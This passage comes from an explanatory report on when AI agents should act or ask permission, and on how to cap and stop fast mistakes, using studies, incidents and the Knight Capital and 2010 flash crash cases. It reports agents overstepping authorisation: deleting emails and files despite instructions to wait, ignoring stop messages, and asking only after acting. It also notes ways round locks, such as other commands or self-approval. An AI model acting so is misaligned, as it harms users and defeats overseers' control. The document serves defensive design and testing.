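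Pairs are still more informative than a single score. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that asks for permission whenever certain risky words appear. It agreed with the students' majority on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models responded as intended in 22 to 34 pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so the comparison with the models isn't fair, but the result still shows that a system can score well while ignoring most of what matters.

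The students are also a weak standard. There were only three, all with a background in AI, and when two of them agreed on a scenario, the third agreed with them just 74% to 80% of the time. When the user had asked for something narrower than the proposed action, a majority of the students still approved the action in 8 of 12 cases, while the models nearly always held back. A customer whose calendar the agent was about to edit might well want it to hold back.

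The wording of the question also affects how often a model acts. Pochampally put the same scenarios to the models in five equivalent formats. The rate of acting changed by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model.

### Acting instead of judging

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models no longer saw a proposed action and had to work out for themselves what to do. They could ask the user a question at any point. Every model asked for permission less often than when it was judging, and these four show how much the difference varied:

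| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked more often than any other model when judging, but less often than all but one when acting. Its judging results would therefore have been a poor reason to choose it as a cautious agent.

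Little of the drop can be due to the models finding safer ways to do the task and so having less to ask about, because two reviewers estimated that about 95% of the models' calls to the proposed tool did what the original proposal would have done. But the two tests differ in several other ways. For instance, only the first mentions permission. Pochampally can't say which difference was responsible.

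When a model did ask, Pochampally answered with a plain yes. The model then acted 97.5% of the time if it had simply asked for permission, but only a third of the time if it had asked about timing, since "yes" doesn't answer a question about when. At the shop, a second question could mean another 15-minute wait and another $15,000, so the agent should phrase its proposals so that an engineer can answer with one word.

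The models did much better with explicit rules. A rule might allow the agent to move a meeting if everyone attending is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. Three models applied such rules with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. When the rules were in ordinary language, their few errors were all needless questions. In 268 attempts in another experiment, no model took an action that the user had just refused. These were short, artificial tasks with the rule in plain view, but they suggest that an organisation can avoid many mistakes by writing down when its agent must ask.

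### Overreach under ordinary pressure

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overreach when nothing prevents them. They collected 44 real cases of overreach and built 286 tasks from them. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent overreaches if it posts a reply from the user's account.

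The researchers ran each task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best configuration to 26.6% for the worst.

The tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone astray, so the one-in-five rate of overreach is higher than it would be in everyday work. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance for each task, so they may have missed others.

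More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overreach, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. An organisation that lets its agent think for longer may therefore get a slower agent that oversteps just as often. More than a third of the overreach occurred in tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct harm, so a test that checked only for damage would have missed it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ordinary pressure with malicious instructions, such as a forged policy or a planted command to take the forbidden action. Ordinary pressure came from things like these:

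- a vague instruction, or an old one that no longer applied
- an approved procedure with more steps than a forbidden shortcut
- someone without authority who made the action sound reasonable

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% under malicious instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful results more than to stay within what the user authorised. Another likely reason is that a shortcut looks more like part of the job than a planted command does. The experiment didn't test either explanation. The comparison also depends on the quality of the attacks, and a skilled attacker might get agents to overreach more often than the researchers did.

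The shop could easily create such pressure by accident. If the approved way to withdraw a release takes six steps and a direct command takes one, an agent trying to stop the losses quickly has a reason to use the command.

Agents that asked the user something before finishing the task overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. An agent that recognises a limit may be more likely both to ask and to respect it, so this difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overreached and asked a question, it asked only after it had overreached, so a tester who merely counted questions would give agents credit for asking too late.

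### What users complain about

User complaints are another source of evidence. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent did a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 6,623. In 276 of these, the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it asked for permission it didn't need.

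The posts don't show that missed questions are more than three times as common as needless ones. They can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks these users gave their agents. People also write about what annoys or alarms them. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, those who rated needless questions gave them an average severity of 1.9 out of 5, and few people would bother to write a post about something so minor. A missed question may go unreported because the user never finds out about it. Participants generally expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, and they rated acting without asking as both serious and hard to notice.

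The survey confirmed that complaints are a poor guide to how often failures occur. Participants read descriptions of failures and said which ones they had experienced. The ranking of failures by these answers had almost no correlation with the ranking by number of Reddit posts (0.03) or with what participants had recalled before seeing the descriptions (−0.06). For example, 13 of the 16 participants said they had experienced excessive flattery from an agent, but none had mentioned it unprompted.

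Complaints therefore help show what can go wrong, but measuring how often it does requires a test or a sample of the agent's logged actions. Mittal and colleagues also asked users how they would prevent a failure from recurring. The most common answer, at 36% of the longer-term remedies, was to change the agent's instructions. When an agent had overstepped its authority, users also tended to suggest changing its permissions, which is usually the better remedy.

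### Summer Yue's inbox

The safety researcher mentioned earlier, whose agent kept deleting her emails, was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox and told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Krebs on Security, 2026).

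The agent had handled a smaller test inbox well enough to earn Yue's trust. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports her explanation that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's working memory. Her instruction to wait may have dropped out of the condensed version.

Nobody has confirmed Yue's explanation. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes the agent as saying afterwards that it remembered the rule and had violated it, which seems to contradict her. But she had just asked whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval, so the agent could have taken its answer from her question.

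If Yue is right, the near-perfect results with explicit rules hold only if the rule is still in the model's context when it acts. Pochampally's tests kept it there, but an organisation can't count on that in a long task.

### Making an agent advise only

An agent that can act is an acting system even if it has been told only to advise. OpenClaw had permission to delete Yue's emails, so it was an acting system that was supposed to wait. If it had been unable to delete anything, it would have been an advisory system, because forgetting the instruction would have led at worst to a bad suggestion.

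Yue could have given the agent permission only to read the inbox and write a list of suggested deletions. Once Yue approved the list, a separate, simple program would delete exactly those messages. Approving a specific list is safer than approving a plan to "clean up", which leaves the agent to decide what to delete.

This arrangement adds almost no delay compared with an agent that reliably asks, since the person has to read the proposal either way. If the shop wants approval for database restores, a separate program can start the restore as soon as an engineer approves it, so the agent never needs permission to restore anything.

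The lock has to cover every route to the action, including stray tokens like the one in the PocketOS case. An agent that can run any command may be able to carry out a blocked action through a different command, and an agent that can edit the record of approvals can approve its own proposals. An automatic reviewer is a weaker barrier than withholding the permission, because it sometimes lets through actions the agent wasn't authorized to take. The best way to check that an agent is only advisory is to order it, on a copy of the system, to carry out the action without approval and confirm that it fails.

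Permissions work well for actions that always need approval. They help less when an agent should sometimes take an action alone and sometimes ask first, because an agent with permission to take the action can usually take it in both cases. Software can enforce the distinction if it depends on something measurable, such as the loss per minute. Otherwise, the organisation has to rely on the agent's judgement, and so needs to test it.

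### A test for one's own agent

The test should use matched pairs from the agent's own work. The shop could start with these:

| Feature that changes | The agent should act | The agent should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Restore the database after taking a snapshot | Restore it when the snapshot has failed |
| Cost of waiting | Withdraw a release that loses $1,000 a minute | Withdraw a release that loses $10 a minute |
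| The instruction | "Fix the payment failures" | "Find out why payments are failing" |

The shop has an advantage over Pochampally because the break-even rule gives the right answer for the first two pairs without anyone's opinion. For the third, whoever is responsible for the payment service has to decide what the instruction permits. If two engineers disagree, the shop should rewrite the instruction before it blames the agent for misreading it. Someone other than the author should check that each pair changes only one thing. It also helps to include some pairs that differ only in wording, where the agent's decision should stay the same. The reversibility classes can suggest further actions to test.

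The agent should then carry out the tasks with its real tools in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. The forbidden action has to be possible there, or the test will measure the access controls instead of the agent's judgement. The prompt shouldn't reveal that the test is about permission. The sandbox should hold as much data as the real system and include ordinary pressures, such as a tempting shortcut or an outdated instruction. Someone should play the engineer, taking a realistic time to answer and sometimes refusing. The simulated user in Zhang and colleagues' tests was available whenever an agent asked, so their results can't show whether an agent would act without an answer after waiting ten minutes.

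The tester should count missed questions and needless questions separately. The rate of missed questions is the share of should-ask cases in which the agent acted first, even if it asked afterwards. The rate of needless questions is the share of should-act cases in which it asked. In a balanced test, an agent that always asks and one that never asks would both get half the cases right, but the first would have no missed questions and 100% needless ones.

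Which agent is better depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose one agent misses 20% of the questions it should ask and asks needlessly in 29% of the other cases, while a second has rates of 55% and 19%. These are close to the rates Pochampally found for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged against the students. If the shop has one database restore for every withdrawal, the first agent's errors cost about $9,200 per pair of alerts and the second's about $17,100. With ten withdrawals for every restore, the second agent is cheaper, because its errors cost about $39,800 per group of eleven alerts and the first's about $43,900. The shop could avoid both kinds of error in this example by locking all restores and allowing all withdrawals, so it should first settle what it can with permissions.

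As with the Utah acne pilot, a clean record in a small test doesn't rule out rare mistakes. If an agent asks in each of 60 different cases where it should, its true rate of missed questions could still be as high as 5%. Running the same case several times can reveal inconsistent behaviour. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in every configuration, and the agent overreached at least once in 24% of the task-configuration combinations. But you can't learn much from 60 runs of one case about how the agent will behave in other situations.

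The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the amount of data the agent handles. Yue's agent had worked well for weeks before she connected it to a larger inbox.

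## Limiting the damage from fast mistakes

However well an organisation tests its agent, some mistakes will get through, and a fast agent can repeat one many times before anyone notices. The damage is roughly

damage = actions per minute × minutes until someone stops them × cost per action.

The minutes between an agent's first wrong action and the moment a stop takes effect are also a decision latency. A company that removes approval to save time may therefore still depend on the person who was slow to approve actions, now to stop a growing loss.

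### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. That post is the only source for the account and is no longer available, though TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and others covered it.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment in which 614 folders were links to the live files. The agent mistook the links for ordinary folders and followed them, deleting about 55,550 files instead of about 7,300. It also deleted the old versions stored in the project's local Git repository. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that commenters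 criticised the lack of remote backups.

If an alarm had sounded at the first wrong deletion and the developer had stopped the agent one minute later, about 28,000 files would still have been lost. A cap of 100 deletions a minute would have limited that loss to 100 files, but it would also have applied to the 7,300 deletions the developer wanted.

| Protection | Live files lost | Delay to the intended deletions |
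|---|---|---|
| Alarm answered after one minute | About 28,000 | None |
| Stop after 8,000 deletions in total | At most 8,000 | None |
| 100 deletions a minute, alarm answered after one minute | At most 100 | 73 minutes |
| Trial on one of the 614 folders, then a check | About 80 on average | One check |

Each of these safeguards can fail. If nobody answers the alarm, the cap only spreads the loss over nine hours. The total works only if someone knows roughly how many files the job should delete, and the trial works only if someone checks the live files afterwards.

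The cap also has to count deletions rather than the agent's commands. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the deletions came from a cleanup script that the agent had written, so software that counted commands might have counted only one.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated systems made fast, repeated errors before language models existed. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

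Knight had written new code for a trading programme that opened that morning. A technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that had once switched on the old code, and it did so again on the eighth server. The old code had stopped sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count without retesting the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders and produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

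That is about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes, at an average loss of $115 each. No single trade would have worried anyone.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and nothing connected it to the program that sent the orders. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, over 3,000 times the limit. If the positions grew steadily, an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within the first second.

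The staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old code there as well while the system was still trading. They could have disconnected the system, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so. A stop control is of limited use if people have to diagnose the fault before they feel allowed to use it.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days. But the programme didn't open until 1 August, so this gradual installation didn't test the code on the orders it was meant for.

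In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule that requires brokers to have controls that stop orders from reaching the market if they exceed preset financial limits or look like errors or duplicates. Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from July 2011 and with all of it from the end of November 2011. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under this rule. The penalty was small compared with the loss, and the risk of such a loss was already a strong reason to have a limit that worked.

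### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the crash of 6 May 2010, many programs reacted to each other, whereas at Knight one program repeated one error. The official account of the crash is a joint report by SEC staff and the futures regulator, the CFTC, released that September and listed on the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Fast traders bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them on, largely to each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same investor had taken over five hours.

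The 9% did not work as a speed limit because the program's own sales helped raise the trading volume that determined how fast it could sell. A limit on an agent should be a fixed number, or at least depend on something the agent can't change.

In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the price of the future fell by more than 5%. The exchange's software then paused trading in it for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave other traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The price then began to recover, and it kept rising while the selling program ran for several more minutes. Interrupting the reactions between traders seems to have been enough to stop the fall.

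It did less for individual shares, many of which kept falling. Some traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's records, found that fast traders didn't cause the crash, although many people blamed them. It also found that they had traded that day much as they had on the three days before. If so, testing each program separately would probably not have revealed the danger.

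In June the SEC (2010) approved five-minute trading pauses for any S&P 500 share whose price moves 10% within five minutes. In September the SEC (2010) extended the pauses to about a thousand large companies and some funds. The rule on limits, which Knight later broke, followed in November. Regulators then approved price bands, which prevent trades too far from the recent price instead of reacting to them afterwards. Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks* gives February 2013 as the planned start for the bands.

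A single agent can also react to the effects of its own actions. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent may make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it. Suppose five servers share the shop's traffic and each is 75% busy. An agent restarts one because it seems slow. The other four are now 94% busy and slow down, so the agent restarts another. The remaining three would need to run at 125% of capacity, so the shop goes offline.

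### Limits that work without the agent's cooperation

A limit on how many actions an agent takes or how much money it spends causes no delay until the agent reaches it. It can also save time, because an organisation that knows the worst case may not need to approve each step. Huang and Zhou give the example of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which can run without asking for approval because a sandbox restricts what it can damage. Limits are hard to set, however. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that a limit protects little if it is too loose and blocks work that is merely unusual if it is too tight.

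Software can check an agent's total usage before or after each action. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor outside the agent that adds up the agent's usage after each action and halts the agent once it passes the limit. The cost of a call to a language model is known only when the call ends, so an agent that has spent $95 of a $100 budget could still make a $20 call. *RATION* (2026) instead adds the proposed action to the running total before allowing it.

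How a system responds when an agent reaches a limit matters as much as where the limit is set. *RATION* blocks an action that breaks an explicit rule. When an agent crosses a threshold for unusual behaviour, it only prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half. If the threshold started at 100 deletions, sixteen prompts would raise it past 48,218. An agent that has mistaken links for folders will probably answer each prompt the same way.

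Some limits exist only as instructions. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts a case from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the freeze, but no software enforced it. The paper suggests asking which test would fail if someone removed the enforcement of a limit, because if none would, nobody knows whether the limit works. It reports that this question exposed a gap in its own software.

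An automatic pause responds to the results of an agent's actions instead of their number. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage servers. The agent loses permission to act after several failed repairs of the same thing, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it, and a person takes over. This would probably have stopped the restarts at the first or second server. However, such pauses keep a service available by abandoning the task, as *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes.

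The stop control should also sit outside the agent, partly because an agent can ignore messages telling it to stop, as Summer Yue's did. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends enforcing rules in a separate service, which can block a forbidden action even if an attacker has taken control of the agent's planning. The stop has to reach everything the agent started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises that shutting down a lead agent should also shut down its sub-agents, and that each agent should expire after a set time in case the shutdown signal never arrives. Limits should also apply to all the sub-agents combined, since twenty sub-agents that are each allowed 100 deletions a minute can delete 2,000 a minute between them.

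*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) reports that checking an action this way took a few millionths of a second in a test of the core software, although the full system hasn't been tried on a live agent. The bigger problem comes when the checking service breaks down, because Tallam's design would then block every action. That prevents wrong actions, but at the shop it would also leave a faulty release live until an engineer withdrew it.

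### A cap and a trial at the shop

Suppose the shop's bank has an outage and the agent blames the latest release. It withdraws that release, sees that payments still fail, and withdraws the one before it. If the agent makes one wrong withdrawal a minute and an engineer stops it after 15 minutes, the damage is 1 × 15 × $3,000, or $45,000.

To limit this loss, the shop should cap all withdrawals, right or wrong. The budget suggested earlier, $15,000 of wrong withdrawals a month, would not work because nobody knows during the outage that the withdrawals are wrong. If the agent needs approval for more than one withdrawal an hour, the loss falls to about $3,000. But if a second release in the same hour really is faulty, its withdrawal has to wait, which costs about $15,000. The cap is worth having if more than about a quarter of the withdrawals it delays belong to a runaway series.

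A pause based on results works better here. If payments recover after the first withdrawal, the agent was probably right and can keep its authority. If they don't, it has to ask before withdrawing anything else.

The shop could also try each withdrawal on a small part of the service first. The agent restores the old version on a tenth of the servers and waits two minutes. If payments recover on those servers but not on the rest, the release is at fault and the agent withdraws it everywhere. If payments fail equally on both groups, something else is the cause.

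While the trial runs, nine tenths of the service keeps losing money, which adds $1,800 for each faulty release. Suppose the trial always gives the right answer and a wrong withdrawal on a tenth of the servers costs a tenth as much:

| | Expected cost per alert |
|---|---|
| Withdraw everywhere at once | $1,200 |
| Try it on a tenth of the servers first | $2,550 |
| Ask an engineer | $14,510 |

At the shop's figures, the two-minute trial costs more than it saves. It becomes cheaper than acting at once when a wrong withdrawal costs more than $18,000, whereas asking an engineer becomes cheaper than acting at once only above $169,375. For moderately expensive mistakes, a trial is therefore a much better check than asking an engineer.

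This test needs enough payments to measure. If the shop takes 100 payments a minute, a tenth of the servers handles only 20 in two minutes. A fault that makes 30% of payments fail would almost certainly show up among them. If the fault affects only 5%, all 20 would still succeed 36% of the time, so the agent could conclude that withdrawing had helped when it had no effect.

The shop would gain more by releasing new software to a tenth of its customers first. A faulty release would then cost the shop about $100 a minute at the start, so waiting 15 minutes for an engineer would cost $1,500 instead of $15,000. Gradual releases make it much less urgent to have an agent that withdraws faulty software quickly.

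### Making the agent cause the outage

Outsiders can deliberately trigger an automatic response. Some websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a customer's username can lock that customer out without breaking into the account.

Suppose 2 of the shop's 100 payments a minute normally fail. Just after a new release, an attacker submits 50 more with invalid cards. Now 52 of 150 fail, or 35%, and the agent withdraws a sound release. That costs the shop $3,000 and the attacker very little. It's worse if the release fixed a security flaw, because the agent has restored the version the attacker knows how to exploit.

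A cap limits how often this can work, but an attacker can deliberately use it up so that the next real fault has to wait for an engineer. Better evidence is a stronger defence. For example, the agent could count only payments from established customers, which are harder to fake. The small trial also helps, because invalid cards would fail equally on both versions. That may justify the trial's two-minute delay for a shop that expects attacks, even though the trial loses money on ordinary alerts.

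### Copies that fail together

Suppose a company runs 20 shops, each with its own copy of the agent and all using the same bank. If the agents' errors were independent, one alert at each shop would lead to two wrong withdrawals on average, and 20 at once would be practically impossible. But copies of one model responding to the same outage may well all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, there is a 90% chance that none of them is wrong and a 10% chance that all are. The average loss is still $6,000, but one time in ten the company loses $60,000, a risk it would miss if it looked only at the record of a single shop.

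For the same reason, copies of an agent are poor checks on each other. If three independent agents are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time.

There is some evidence that related models share weaknesses. In August 2026 one Claude model deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory, according to *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* in Tom's Hardware. Another mistook a home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, also in Tom's Hardware. With the September case, these are three cases in two months of a Claude model deleting files it should have left alone. This evidence is only suggestive, because so many developers use these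 models that some such accidents are likely, and nobody has compared the number with that for other models.

Using different models at different shops would help somewhat, though models trained on similar data may still give the same wrong answer. The company could also update the model in one shop before the others, and set a limit across all 20 shops as well as in each. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes graded pauses for large groups of agents, ranging from slowing the most active ones to halting all non-essential activity. For example, if five shops withdrew a release within the same minute, the company could make the other fifteen ask before withdrawing it. If the release were faulty everywhere, asking first would cost those fifteen shops $15,000 each.
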